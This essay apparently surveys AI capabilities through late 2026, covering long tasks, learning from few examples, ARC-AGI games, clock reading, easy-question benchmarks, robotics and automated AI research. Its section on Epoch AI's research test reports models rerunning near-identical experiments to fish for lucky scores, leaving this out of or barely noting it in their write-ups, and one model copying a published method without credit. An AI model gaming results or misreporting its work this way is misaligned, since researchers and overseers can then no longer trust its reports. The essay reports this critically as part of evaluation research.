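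Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a best score of 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best model's work would still be worse than a professional's more often than not. But the best score has risen more than sixteenfold since October 2025, when the index looked like strong evidence that benchmark scores had little to do with paid work.

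The two tests differ in how much a worker must already know. A freelance project comes with a brief and files, because the client expects to hire a stranger. An employee also has to know what colleagues believe, what the organisation will publish and which of several findings matters. Little of this is written down in one place, and people pick it up over months. A model that doesn't keep what it learns from one task to the next starts each job without this knowledge.

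### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some of the longest tasks that AI has completed are rewrites of large programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work, supported by a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

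These projects are far longer than a working week, but they don't show that a model has a time horizon of years. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel, and much of a rewrite can be divided in a similar way. An engineer could also step in, while METR's agents work alone. But the parts of a program depend on one another, so a person or a model has to keep them consistent, and a few years ago no model could have done most of that work.

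A rewrite also suits AI because the new program should do what the old one does. Developers can run both on the same inputs to see where they differ, and the Rust compiler rejects many faulty programs before they run. An agent can therefore find and fix most mistakes within minutes, so they don't compound. By contrast, when GPT-6 Astra misread its blank results as a finding, nothing in the task alerted it to the mistake, and it based everything it wrote afterwards on that mistake.

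Length by itself now explains little about which tasks AI models can do, though the models of early 2025 could fairly be described as weak at long tasks. With an engineer supervising, models can do months of software work if it divides into parts and a test exposes errors early. They can work alone on self-contained tasks that take a newcomer about a week, if success is clearly measurable. They remain unreliable when the goal is vague, when colleagues have the necessary knowledge but haven't written it down, or when a bad decision only becomes visible much later, as in open-ended research. Many such tasks are long, which made the weakness look like a problem with length, but models can also fail at ones that take a person only an afternoon.

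## Learning something new from few examples

New employees also start without the unwritten knowledge their job requires, but most pick it up within months, often learning a piece of it from a single remark or mistake. Whether a model could do the same depends on its sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or unit of experience. People use the term for at least three kinds of learning, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

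| Kind of learning | In a model | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Everything the developer trains it on before release | Everything since birth |
| Learning from the prompt | Examples and feedback in the text it is working on, with no change to its weights | Working out a new card game in an evening |
| Lasting learning | Whatever it keeps from one job for use in the next | Getting better at a job over the years |

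People and models differ in how long they keep what they learn from a few examples. A person who works out a card game in an evening usually still knows it a week later, while a model that learns the game in one conversation starts the next without it unless someone has saved the text.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

An English-speaking child hears about 100 million words by the age of 12, according to the estimate used in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). At about 1.3 tokens per English word, that is about 115,000 times the number of words the child hears.

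*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* describes the gap between the amount of language a model trains on and the amount a child receives as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give more than five. The smaller number fits GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, about 2,300 times a child's total. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish training token counts for their latest models.

The ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, because Llama 3 also learned law, chemistry and several languages, which no 12-year-old has done. A child also learns from more than words, since she takes in far more raw data through her eyes than her ears, and she can ask questions and see how people react. But sight can't be essential, because children born blind also learn to speak fluently.

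### Should evolution count as training data?

A neural network starts with random weights, but a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. Some people therefore compare pretraining with evolution and childhood combined, which makes human learning look much less data-efficient.

The size of the genome is a problem for this view. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the liver as well as the brain. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Humans also had no chance to evolve a knowledge of algebra, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Evolution could produce a good way of learning and some basic expectations, such as that objects still exist when hidden. AI researchers provide the equivalent when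 they design a network and its training method, and nobody counts their failed experiments as training data.

Evolution probably explains much of why people can learn from so few examples. But an employer who wants to know how many examples a worker will need for an unfamiliar task has no reason to care where the worker's ability came from. The generality claim is also about unfamiliar tasks, so the number of new examples a learner needs matters more for judging that claim than the origin of the learner's ability.

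### Training on a child's ration

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, has entrants train models on roughly as much language as a child gets. Entrants in its Strict track may use 100 million words, and those in Strict-Small 10 million. The text includes recorded speech to children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the 2026 edition. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organisers hope to find more efficient training methods and to build models similar enough to children that researchers can learn something about how people learn language by experimenting on them.

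Many of the tests are about grammar. For example, a test might pair "The keys to the cabinet are here" with "The keys to the cabinet is here", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

The rules allow more training than the word limits suggest. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the size of the corpus from total exposure, which counts repeated readings. A model in the Strict track may read its 100 million words ten times, for a total exposure of a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The rules also don't limit computing power, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

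Successful entrants use this freedom to get more practice out of the same text. Edman and Fraser's system, which won the 2025 Strict-Small ranking for language tasks, learns to guess hidden words in a sentence and adapts which words it hides as training goes on. Other strong entries combined this exercise with ordinary next-word prediction. Recursive transformers pass the text through the same layers several times, which also uses more computation on each sentence. These methods bring the amount of text a model needs closer to what a child needs, but a model that has mastered grammar this way still lacks most of what a 12-year-old knows about the world.

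### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

The main test of learning from a few examples is a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first in 2019 and defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills.

Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a new grid that the solver must change in the same way. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair is black with wandering green lines. In the second grid, every black cell enclosed by a green line has turned yellow. The solver gets a new grid in which some lines form closed loops and others have gaps, and must colour the enclosed cells yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle in this version. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

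Language models were very bad at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although models improved enormously at exams over the same period. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, as Chollet reported in a post quoted by Willison (2024). The average person gets about 64% on a public set of these puzzles.

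The second version, from March 2025, keeps the format but uses rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's contest with 91.25%, in results published on 4 December. Contest programs have to run offline on modest hardware. One that scored 87% on the public leaderboard ran on four graphics chips for twelve hours.

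However, high scores on these two versions are doubtful evidence of fast learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that leading models had practised on similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model wrote in its reasoning that green was colour 3 and magenta colour 6. ARC puzzles use this numbering, but nobody had given it to the model. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solved ones, so the model has little left to learn during the test.

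### Games without instructions

For the third version, released in March 2026, the foundation built games and deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. Players have to try an action, see what changes, guess the rules and the goal, and then, on later levels, combine what they have learned.

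Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

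The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)<sup>2</sup>

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. A player who needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

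When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, far below the 6.7% that a model would have scored by finishing only the first level of every game at human speed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by these two later models, which did no better. They often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. They sometimes abandoned correct guesses or held on to wrong ones.

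Scores then rose from under 1% to 100% in about nine months.

| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

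The two columns differ because of memory. OpenAI found that the standard software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and eventually its oldest moves too. The model could see what it had done but not why, so it had to work out the game again each turn. A person who forgot the reasons for her moves would also play badly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided that they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the test.

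With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra learned these games from less experience than people did. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people, even once the models could finish the games.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 hidden games. Human testers received $115 for a session of about nine games plus $5 for each game they finished, or $13 to $18 per game, so the model cost roughly 20 to 25 times as much. The run at the lowest reasoning setting cost more than the run at the highest, $23,457 compared with $17,332.

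Outsiders can't check how many similar games GPT-6 Astra was trained on, so practice may explain part of its success. The games are also small, with fixed rules and a definite end, and people who finish one take about eight minutes. ARC Prize does not regard a full score as proof of human-level general intelligence. It plans a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

### Keeping what a model has learned

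Playing a game doesn't change the model's weights. A model's ability to keep what it learns after deployment is called continual learning. GPT-5 scored zero for this kind of memory in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it, because players don't need to remember what they learned in one game to play the next.

Keeping written notes worked well for models in the ARC contests of late 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that try a few moves at a time and save files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The files remain available when the game's text grows too long for the model to take in at once. The agents scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, and Frieder trained no weights on the test games.

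Other programs, including some of the best in the 2024 and 2025 contests, changed their weights during the test by training briefly on the examples in the puzzles they were trying to solve. This technique, called test-time training, raised the top score on the first version's hidden puzzles to 53.5% in 2024. But these programs learn for a single test, while an employee has to add new skills for years without losing the old ones.

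Lasting changes to the weights are risky because new training can damage old abilities, as it did when Huan and colleagues taught a model to imitate mathematics solutions. Companies also serve the same weights to millions of customers, so anything the model learned from one customer would either reach everyone or require a separate copy of the model. Developers who test a model before release would also have to keep testing it if it changed every day.

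Notes avoid these problems, and they suit facts and rules that can be put into words. They are less useful for the kind of judgment that Epoch AI found missing in its tests of office work, such as knowing which of several findings matters. A new recruit who read an experienced analyst's advice on this would still need practice. As of December 2026, models can carry a good deal of information from one job to the next, but there is much less evidence that they get better at the work the way a person does.

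### Knowledgeable but slow?

Critics often argue that language models learn slowly and make up for it with enormous knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. Some use this to explain why AI took longer than expected to cross the human range. Game programs are the usual example of slow learning. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days of training, while a professional who played five games a day for 40 years would play 73,000. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' model made 600,000 attempts at logic puzzles.

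Defenders of the models reply that researchers have seldom tried to save data. DeepMind could easily generate more games of self-play, so it had little reason to make AlphaGo Zero learn from fewer of them. Small systems have made some progress on tests where data is scarce by design. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, a 2025 program that has no pretraining and learns from one puzzle at a time. It solved 20–34% of puzzles in the first version of the ARC test and about 4% in the second. A year later, a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. The two systems' results are only loosely comparable because they learned from different data.

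Size may also matter, because larger networks generally need less data than small ones to reach a given accuracy. By a rough estimate, game-playing networks are about 100 times smaller than large language models, which are in turn 10 to 100 times smaller than the human brain. A small network's slow learning is therefore weak evidence of how a brain-sized one would learn. This gives some reason to doubt the critics' conclusion, but nobody has shown that size alone would close a gap of 100,000 to 1.

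The ARC-AGI-3 results are more direct evidence against the charge of slow learning, because they show a model learning unfamiliar rules faster than people do. GPT-6 Astra's quick learning rests on trillions of tokens of earlier training, but an adult who picks up a new game in eight minutes also relies on decades of experience. Models are still slow learners during training, where they use vastly more data than people, but this is no longer true when they learn from the prompt, at least in short games with fixed rules.

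### Three frames of a falling apple

The classical theory described a mind that needs very little data because it thinks hard about the data it has. In the essay before *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he argued that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of 16-hour days has time for 5,760 of them, far more than any human has in a month.

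Information theory suggests that one or two examples can be enough to identify a rule from a very large number of candidates. Picking out one of N equally likely hypotheses takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits of evidence, so 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one possibility in a million. A grid from the first ARC version, with up to 900 cells in ten colours, can contain as many as 900 × log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 2,990 bits. The hard part is finding the rule, and more thinking helps with that.

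But thinking can't replace missing evidence. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict practically the same fall for an apple, so a superintelligence couldn't work out which one is right from webcam footage of the fall. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would consider both. It would need other observations to choose between them, such as measurements of Mercury's orbit, and in many fields someone has to run an experiment to get the observations needed.

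Pretraining is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky described, since the model learns from a huge amount of text and does a small, fixed amount of computation on each token. Models trained to reason at length are closer to his description. As GPT-6 Astra played, it took notes on objects, positions and rules in its own compact algebraic shorthand and used them to plan several moves ahead, so it needed half as many actions as people. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to outdo Einstein by far more than a factor of two, and on a much harder problem than an eight-minute game.

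## Tasks that are easy for people, such as reading a clock

A model that learns a new game faster than people do can still misread a clock. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of mismatch in 1988, when he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. AI researchers call it Moravec's paradox.

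Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement have been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning. People find seeing effortless because highly refined parts of the brain do it without their noticing.

This explanation supports the classical theory's narrow-band claim but counts against its generality claim. If most of the difficulty of building a mind lies in abilities that the village idiot and Einstein share, the reasoning that separates them may be a small addition to those abilities, as the narrow-band claim implies. But a machine could then acquire that reasoning without the shared abilities, which is the opposite of what the generality claim predicts.

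### Reading 180 clocks

In September 2025 Alek Safar published ClockBench, a benchmark of 180 clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals or unusual orientations. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, he made all the clocks himself so that no model could have seen them in training. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists four kinds of question:

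- Read the time, and the date if the clock shows one, or recognise that the hands are in an impossible position.
- Add or subtract an amount of time.
- Work out the time after one hand turns through a given angle.
- Convert the time from New York to another city.

When the benchmark launched, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly on average, and the best of eleven models read 13.3%. By March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, had reached 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although the report's summary gives the figure as 50.1%. The summary contrasts this result with the gold medal that Google's Gemini Deep Think won at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Those are two different models, but the abilities of single models were just as uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR credited with a 12-hour time horizon in software, read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

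In September, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reported the newest published score, 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People score 90.7% on the current leaderboard.

When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Slightly misjudging a hand's angle puts the answer off by a few minutes, so an error of hours suggests a different mistake, such as confusing the two hands.

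*It's About Time* (2021) presented a neural network built only to read clocks and described an error in which it mistook the minute hand for the hour hand. The clock showed 10:31 with hands of similar length, and the network answered 6:51. At 10:31, the minute hand is just past the 6 and the hour hand is about halfway between the 10 and the 11. At 6:51, the hour hand would be close to the 7, not just past the 6. People use this mismatch to tell which hand is which.

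Evolution explains only part of this weakness. People may have evolved to judge angles and lengths well, but clock faces are far too recent for an ability to read them to have evolved, and children have to learn it. The training images may also have included too few clocks showing different times, as Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*.

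Image generators also have trouble with clocks, often drawing them at 10:10 because watches in advertisements almost always show that time. Cazzaniga (2026, *It's Always 10:10*) asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. When he didn't specify a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When he asked 20 current models for three particular times, all three were correct in 34% of the images, and in 75% when he also supplied a drawing of the correct dial.

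### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) from Google tested a much wider range of easy tasks. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, wording or layout. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

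Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and even the worst solved at least one question in nearly every family. Kelly and colleagues then used a stricter measure, the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

To estimate this, they first calculate the probability that four answers drawn at random from a model's six are all correct. If c of the six are correct, it is

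C(c, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model with five correct answers out of six has 83% accuracy on the question, but its probability of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

| Model | One try | Four tries at the same question, all correct | All 16 tries in a family correct |
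|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when every answer has to be right.

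Repeating the questions also helps to distinguish random errors from consistent failures on particular questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2% chance of failing on each try, independent of the others, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better because almost all its errors were on a few questions it got wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, got many questions right on some tries and wrong on others. A user can reduce these inconsistent errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

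Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since they succeed at least once on nearly every family of questions. But one success in 16 tries is a lenient standard, because a model can meet it while always failing three of a family's four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining failures seem to come more from an inability to answer particular questions than from carelessness.

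### What models find hard

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many answers were close, including more than half of the miscounts. In another 8% of cases, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

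People and the models had almost opposite difficulties. People were least accurate on questions about mathematics and following procedures (76%, against the models' average of 98%) and most accurate on visual questions (84%, against 83%). The human figures cover a larger set of candidate questions, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

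Extra reasoning did little for vision. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length rather than briefly, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions. A likely reason is that models reason mostly in text. If a model doesn't register where a clock hand points when it first processes a picture, it can't recover that information by reasoning longer.

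However, this isn't true of every visual task. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart faced. With more reasoning, Grok improved from 64% to 97% and Gemini from 43% to 64%. Claude hardly changed, and GPT fell from 97% to 93%.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

If a model gets 99% of easy questions right, a researcher who tries 10,000 and keeps only the failures will have about 100 questions, on which the model scored zero. A test made of those questions would make the model look hopeless at easy tasks.

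Kelly and colleagues used a milder version of this filter. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way with seven models. They also dropped a family of questions if fewer than three out of four people had solved its initial question. This second filter and a check for unclear questions raised the average human score from 80% to 91%. Choosing questions that models fail and people pass makes the gap between them look larger than it is across all easy questions, so a jaggedness index based on such a test would be too high.

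The filter affects the published scores less than it might, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing questions. The questions weren't selected using those 16 models' failures, but the models share some weaknesses with the ones used for filtering. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three.

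The same kind of selection can make models look weak at difficult subjects. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the organisers of this expert-level exam rejected any question that a leading model could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, partly because of this rule.

Ordinary benchmarks have the opposite bias. Their designers usually choose tasks that people find hard, so questions about mugs and clock hands seldom appear. The designers also usually report the average score on a single try. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, in addition to its near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Neither score would lead a reader to expect the model to fail one in six families of easy questions on the strict measure.

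But people have no score on the strict measure, because Kelly and colleagues asked each person each question only once, without the variants. On a single try, the best models were more accurate than the average person, who got 91% of the initial questions right. If people's mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their mistakes probably aren't entirely random, so the true figure may be higher, but we can't conclude that the best models are less consistent than people at these tasks. The kinds of mistakes models make are stronger evidence of a jagged profile, since models tend to fail where people do well.

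### Handling objects

Robots are much further behind people. The best program on RLBench, a set of 18 simulated tasks such as picking up and stacking objects, had an average success rate of 89.4% in January 2026, after 100 demonstrations of each task. BEHAVIOR-1K is a harder benchmark of long household chores in simulated homes, and the winner of its 2025 contest completed 12.4% of them. Stanford HAI gives no human score for either benchmark, but most adults do such chores routinely, so they would presumably complete nearly all of them in a real home. Robots do better where little changes from day to day. At a BMW factory, Figure AI's robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds.

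### General progress or targeted repair?

The gaps in vision are closing quickly. On ClockBench, the best score rose from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year. On the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% on the strict measure and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62%. Both models came out after the questions were complete, so how the questions were selected doesn't explain the difference. The figures for household robots are too old to show how much has changed during 2026.

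Such gaps could close because models get better at seeing in general, as the generality claim predicts, or because developers train them on examples of each failure they notice.

The clock results look more like the product of work on that specific weakness than of general ability. On an early ClockBench leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL came first with 39.4%, while GPT-5 Pro, a stronger model in most other respects, scored 11.1%. If general ability determined the scores, GPT-5 Pro should have scored higher. Illingworth argues that the gap narrowed because clock reading became a benchmark and anyone can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like.

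However, targeted training can have narrow effects. After Fu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 5,000 artificial clock images, the model improved on familiar styles, but not on photographs of real clocks or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Repairing the whole skill this way requires training examples of all those variations.

Humanity's First Exam provides better evidence of general progress, because its questions were unpublished when developers trained the models and the scores rose in many categories at once. But the exam's categories were based on failures that people had shared widely on social media, so training on similar examples may explain some of the improvement.

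General ability alone does not make a model reliable at easy tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch AI's office work. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 failed about a quarter of the families on the strict measure, more than three times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra. If refusals and answers that ran out of space had counted as correct, it would still have failed 23%.

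## AI doing AI research

A model that can't read a clock could still set off an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at AI research. Recursive self-improvement requires AI that can make better AI, so the ability to do AI research matters more than any other for the fast-crossing claim. Skill at proving theorems, for example, does little by itself to speed up work on the next model. Whether the process sustains itself (whether Yudkowsky's k is above 1) depends partly on how much of the research AI can do.

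AI researchers choose a question, think of ways to answer it, write code, run experiments on expensive chips and decide what the results mean. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought AI could take over the engineering more easily than coming up with ideas.

### Projects from start to finish

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The models had to beat a strong older method, and Epoch AI compared their improvement over it with SDPO's.

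GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. After Epoch AI corrected for both problems, the figure was 15%, and even that seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve on the older method.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary randomly in a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention its own.

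Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Claude Fable 5 also fell short of the published result when Epoch AI gave it the paper to read. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

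This test was demanding because published methods are the ideas that worked, and many human researchers would also fail to find one with 3,000 hours of chip time. The test covered only one method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance and no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in tabular data that could mislead a model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the results.

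The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on this work. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas. They tested the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

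AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents didn't hide or misrepresent results, so dishonesty doesn't explain their failure.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work. Anthropic has released stronger models since then. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues ran it on one of the questions with different agent software.

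### Research with a score to improve

Agents have done much better when a benchmark showed them whether each change helped. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and revised their ideas based on the scores.

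Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents found a fix for each of ten alignment failures without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while ideas from 28 experienced human researchers closed 20%.

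The comparison favours the agents because their figure is for the best method after many rounds of testing, while the human figure is an average over the ideas people proposed. But AI would have the same advantage in practice, because it is cheap to run. In an earlier experiment, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that after 800 combined hours of work, at about $22 an hour, they had trained a model that almost matched one trained on correct labels.

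A score isn't always enough, since Epoch AI's models had one too. It helps most when many small changes can each raise it, and less when progress depends on a new idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* illustrates the difference with code for AI chips and with a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, people made one of the deeper contributions to the contest by inventing a new way of adjusting a network's weights, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. In January 2026, an AI system improved on the best human version of a piece of chip code by more than 15%. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

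### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running before seeing any scores. *TastyBench* argues that it is especially valuable in AI research because experiments use scarce computing power, and a researcher with good taste learns more from the same number of chips.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether a model can pick which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher and 50% for guessing. It therefore got a little over a third of the way from guessing to the human level.

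With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

The human figure also needs some caution because the researchers looked for cases where people agree, which raises the score. Anthropic explains that they did this because there is no other standard of correctness for proposals nobody has carried out. The experts may share the same mistaken preferences. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had also done little thinking and had no web search.

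If models could reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward to train other models to produce it. Kirgis and colleagues considered this possibility because the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted the agents' drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

AI's success in mathematics doesn't tell us much about research taste. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that a simple prompt can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the solution. Its example is the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in which Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Sumner didn't need to know any mathematics to choose it, because mathematicians had agreed for more than a century that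 it was worth solving. Few problems in AI research are stated as precisely or as widely accepted as important.

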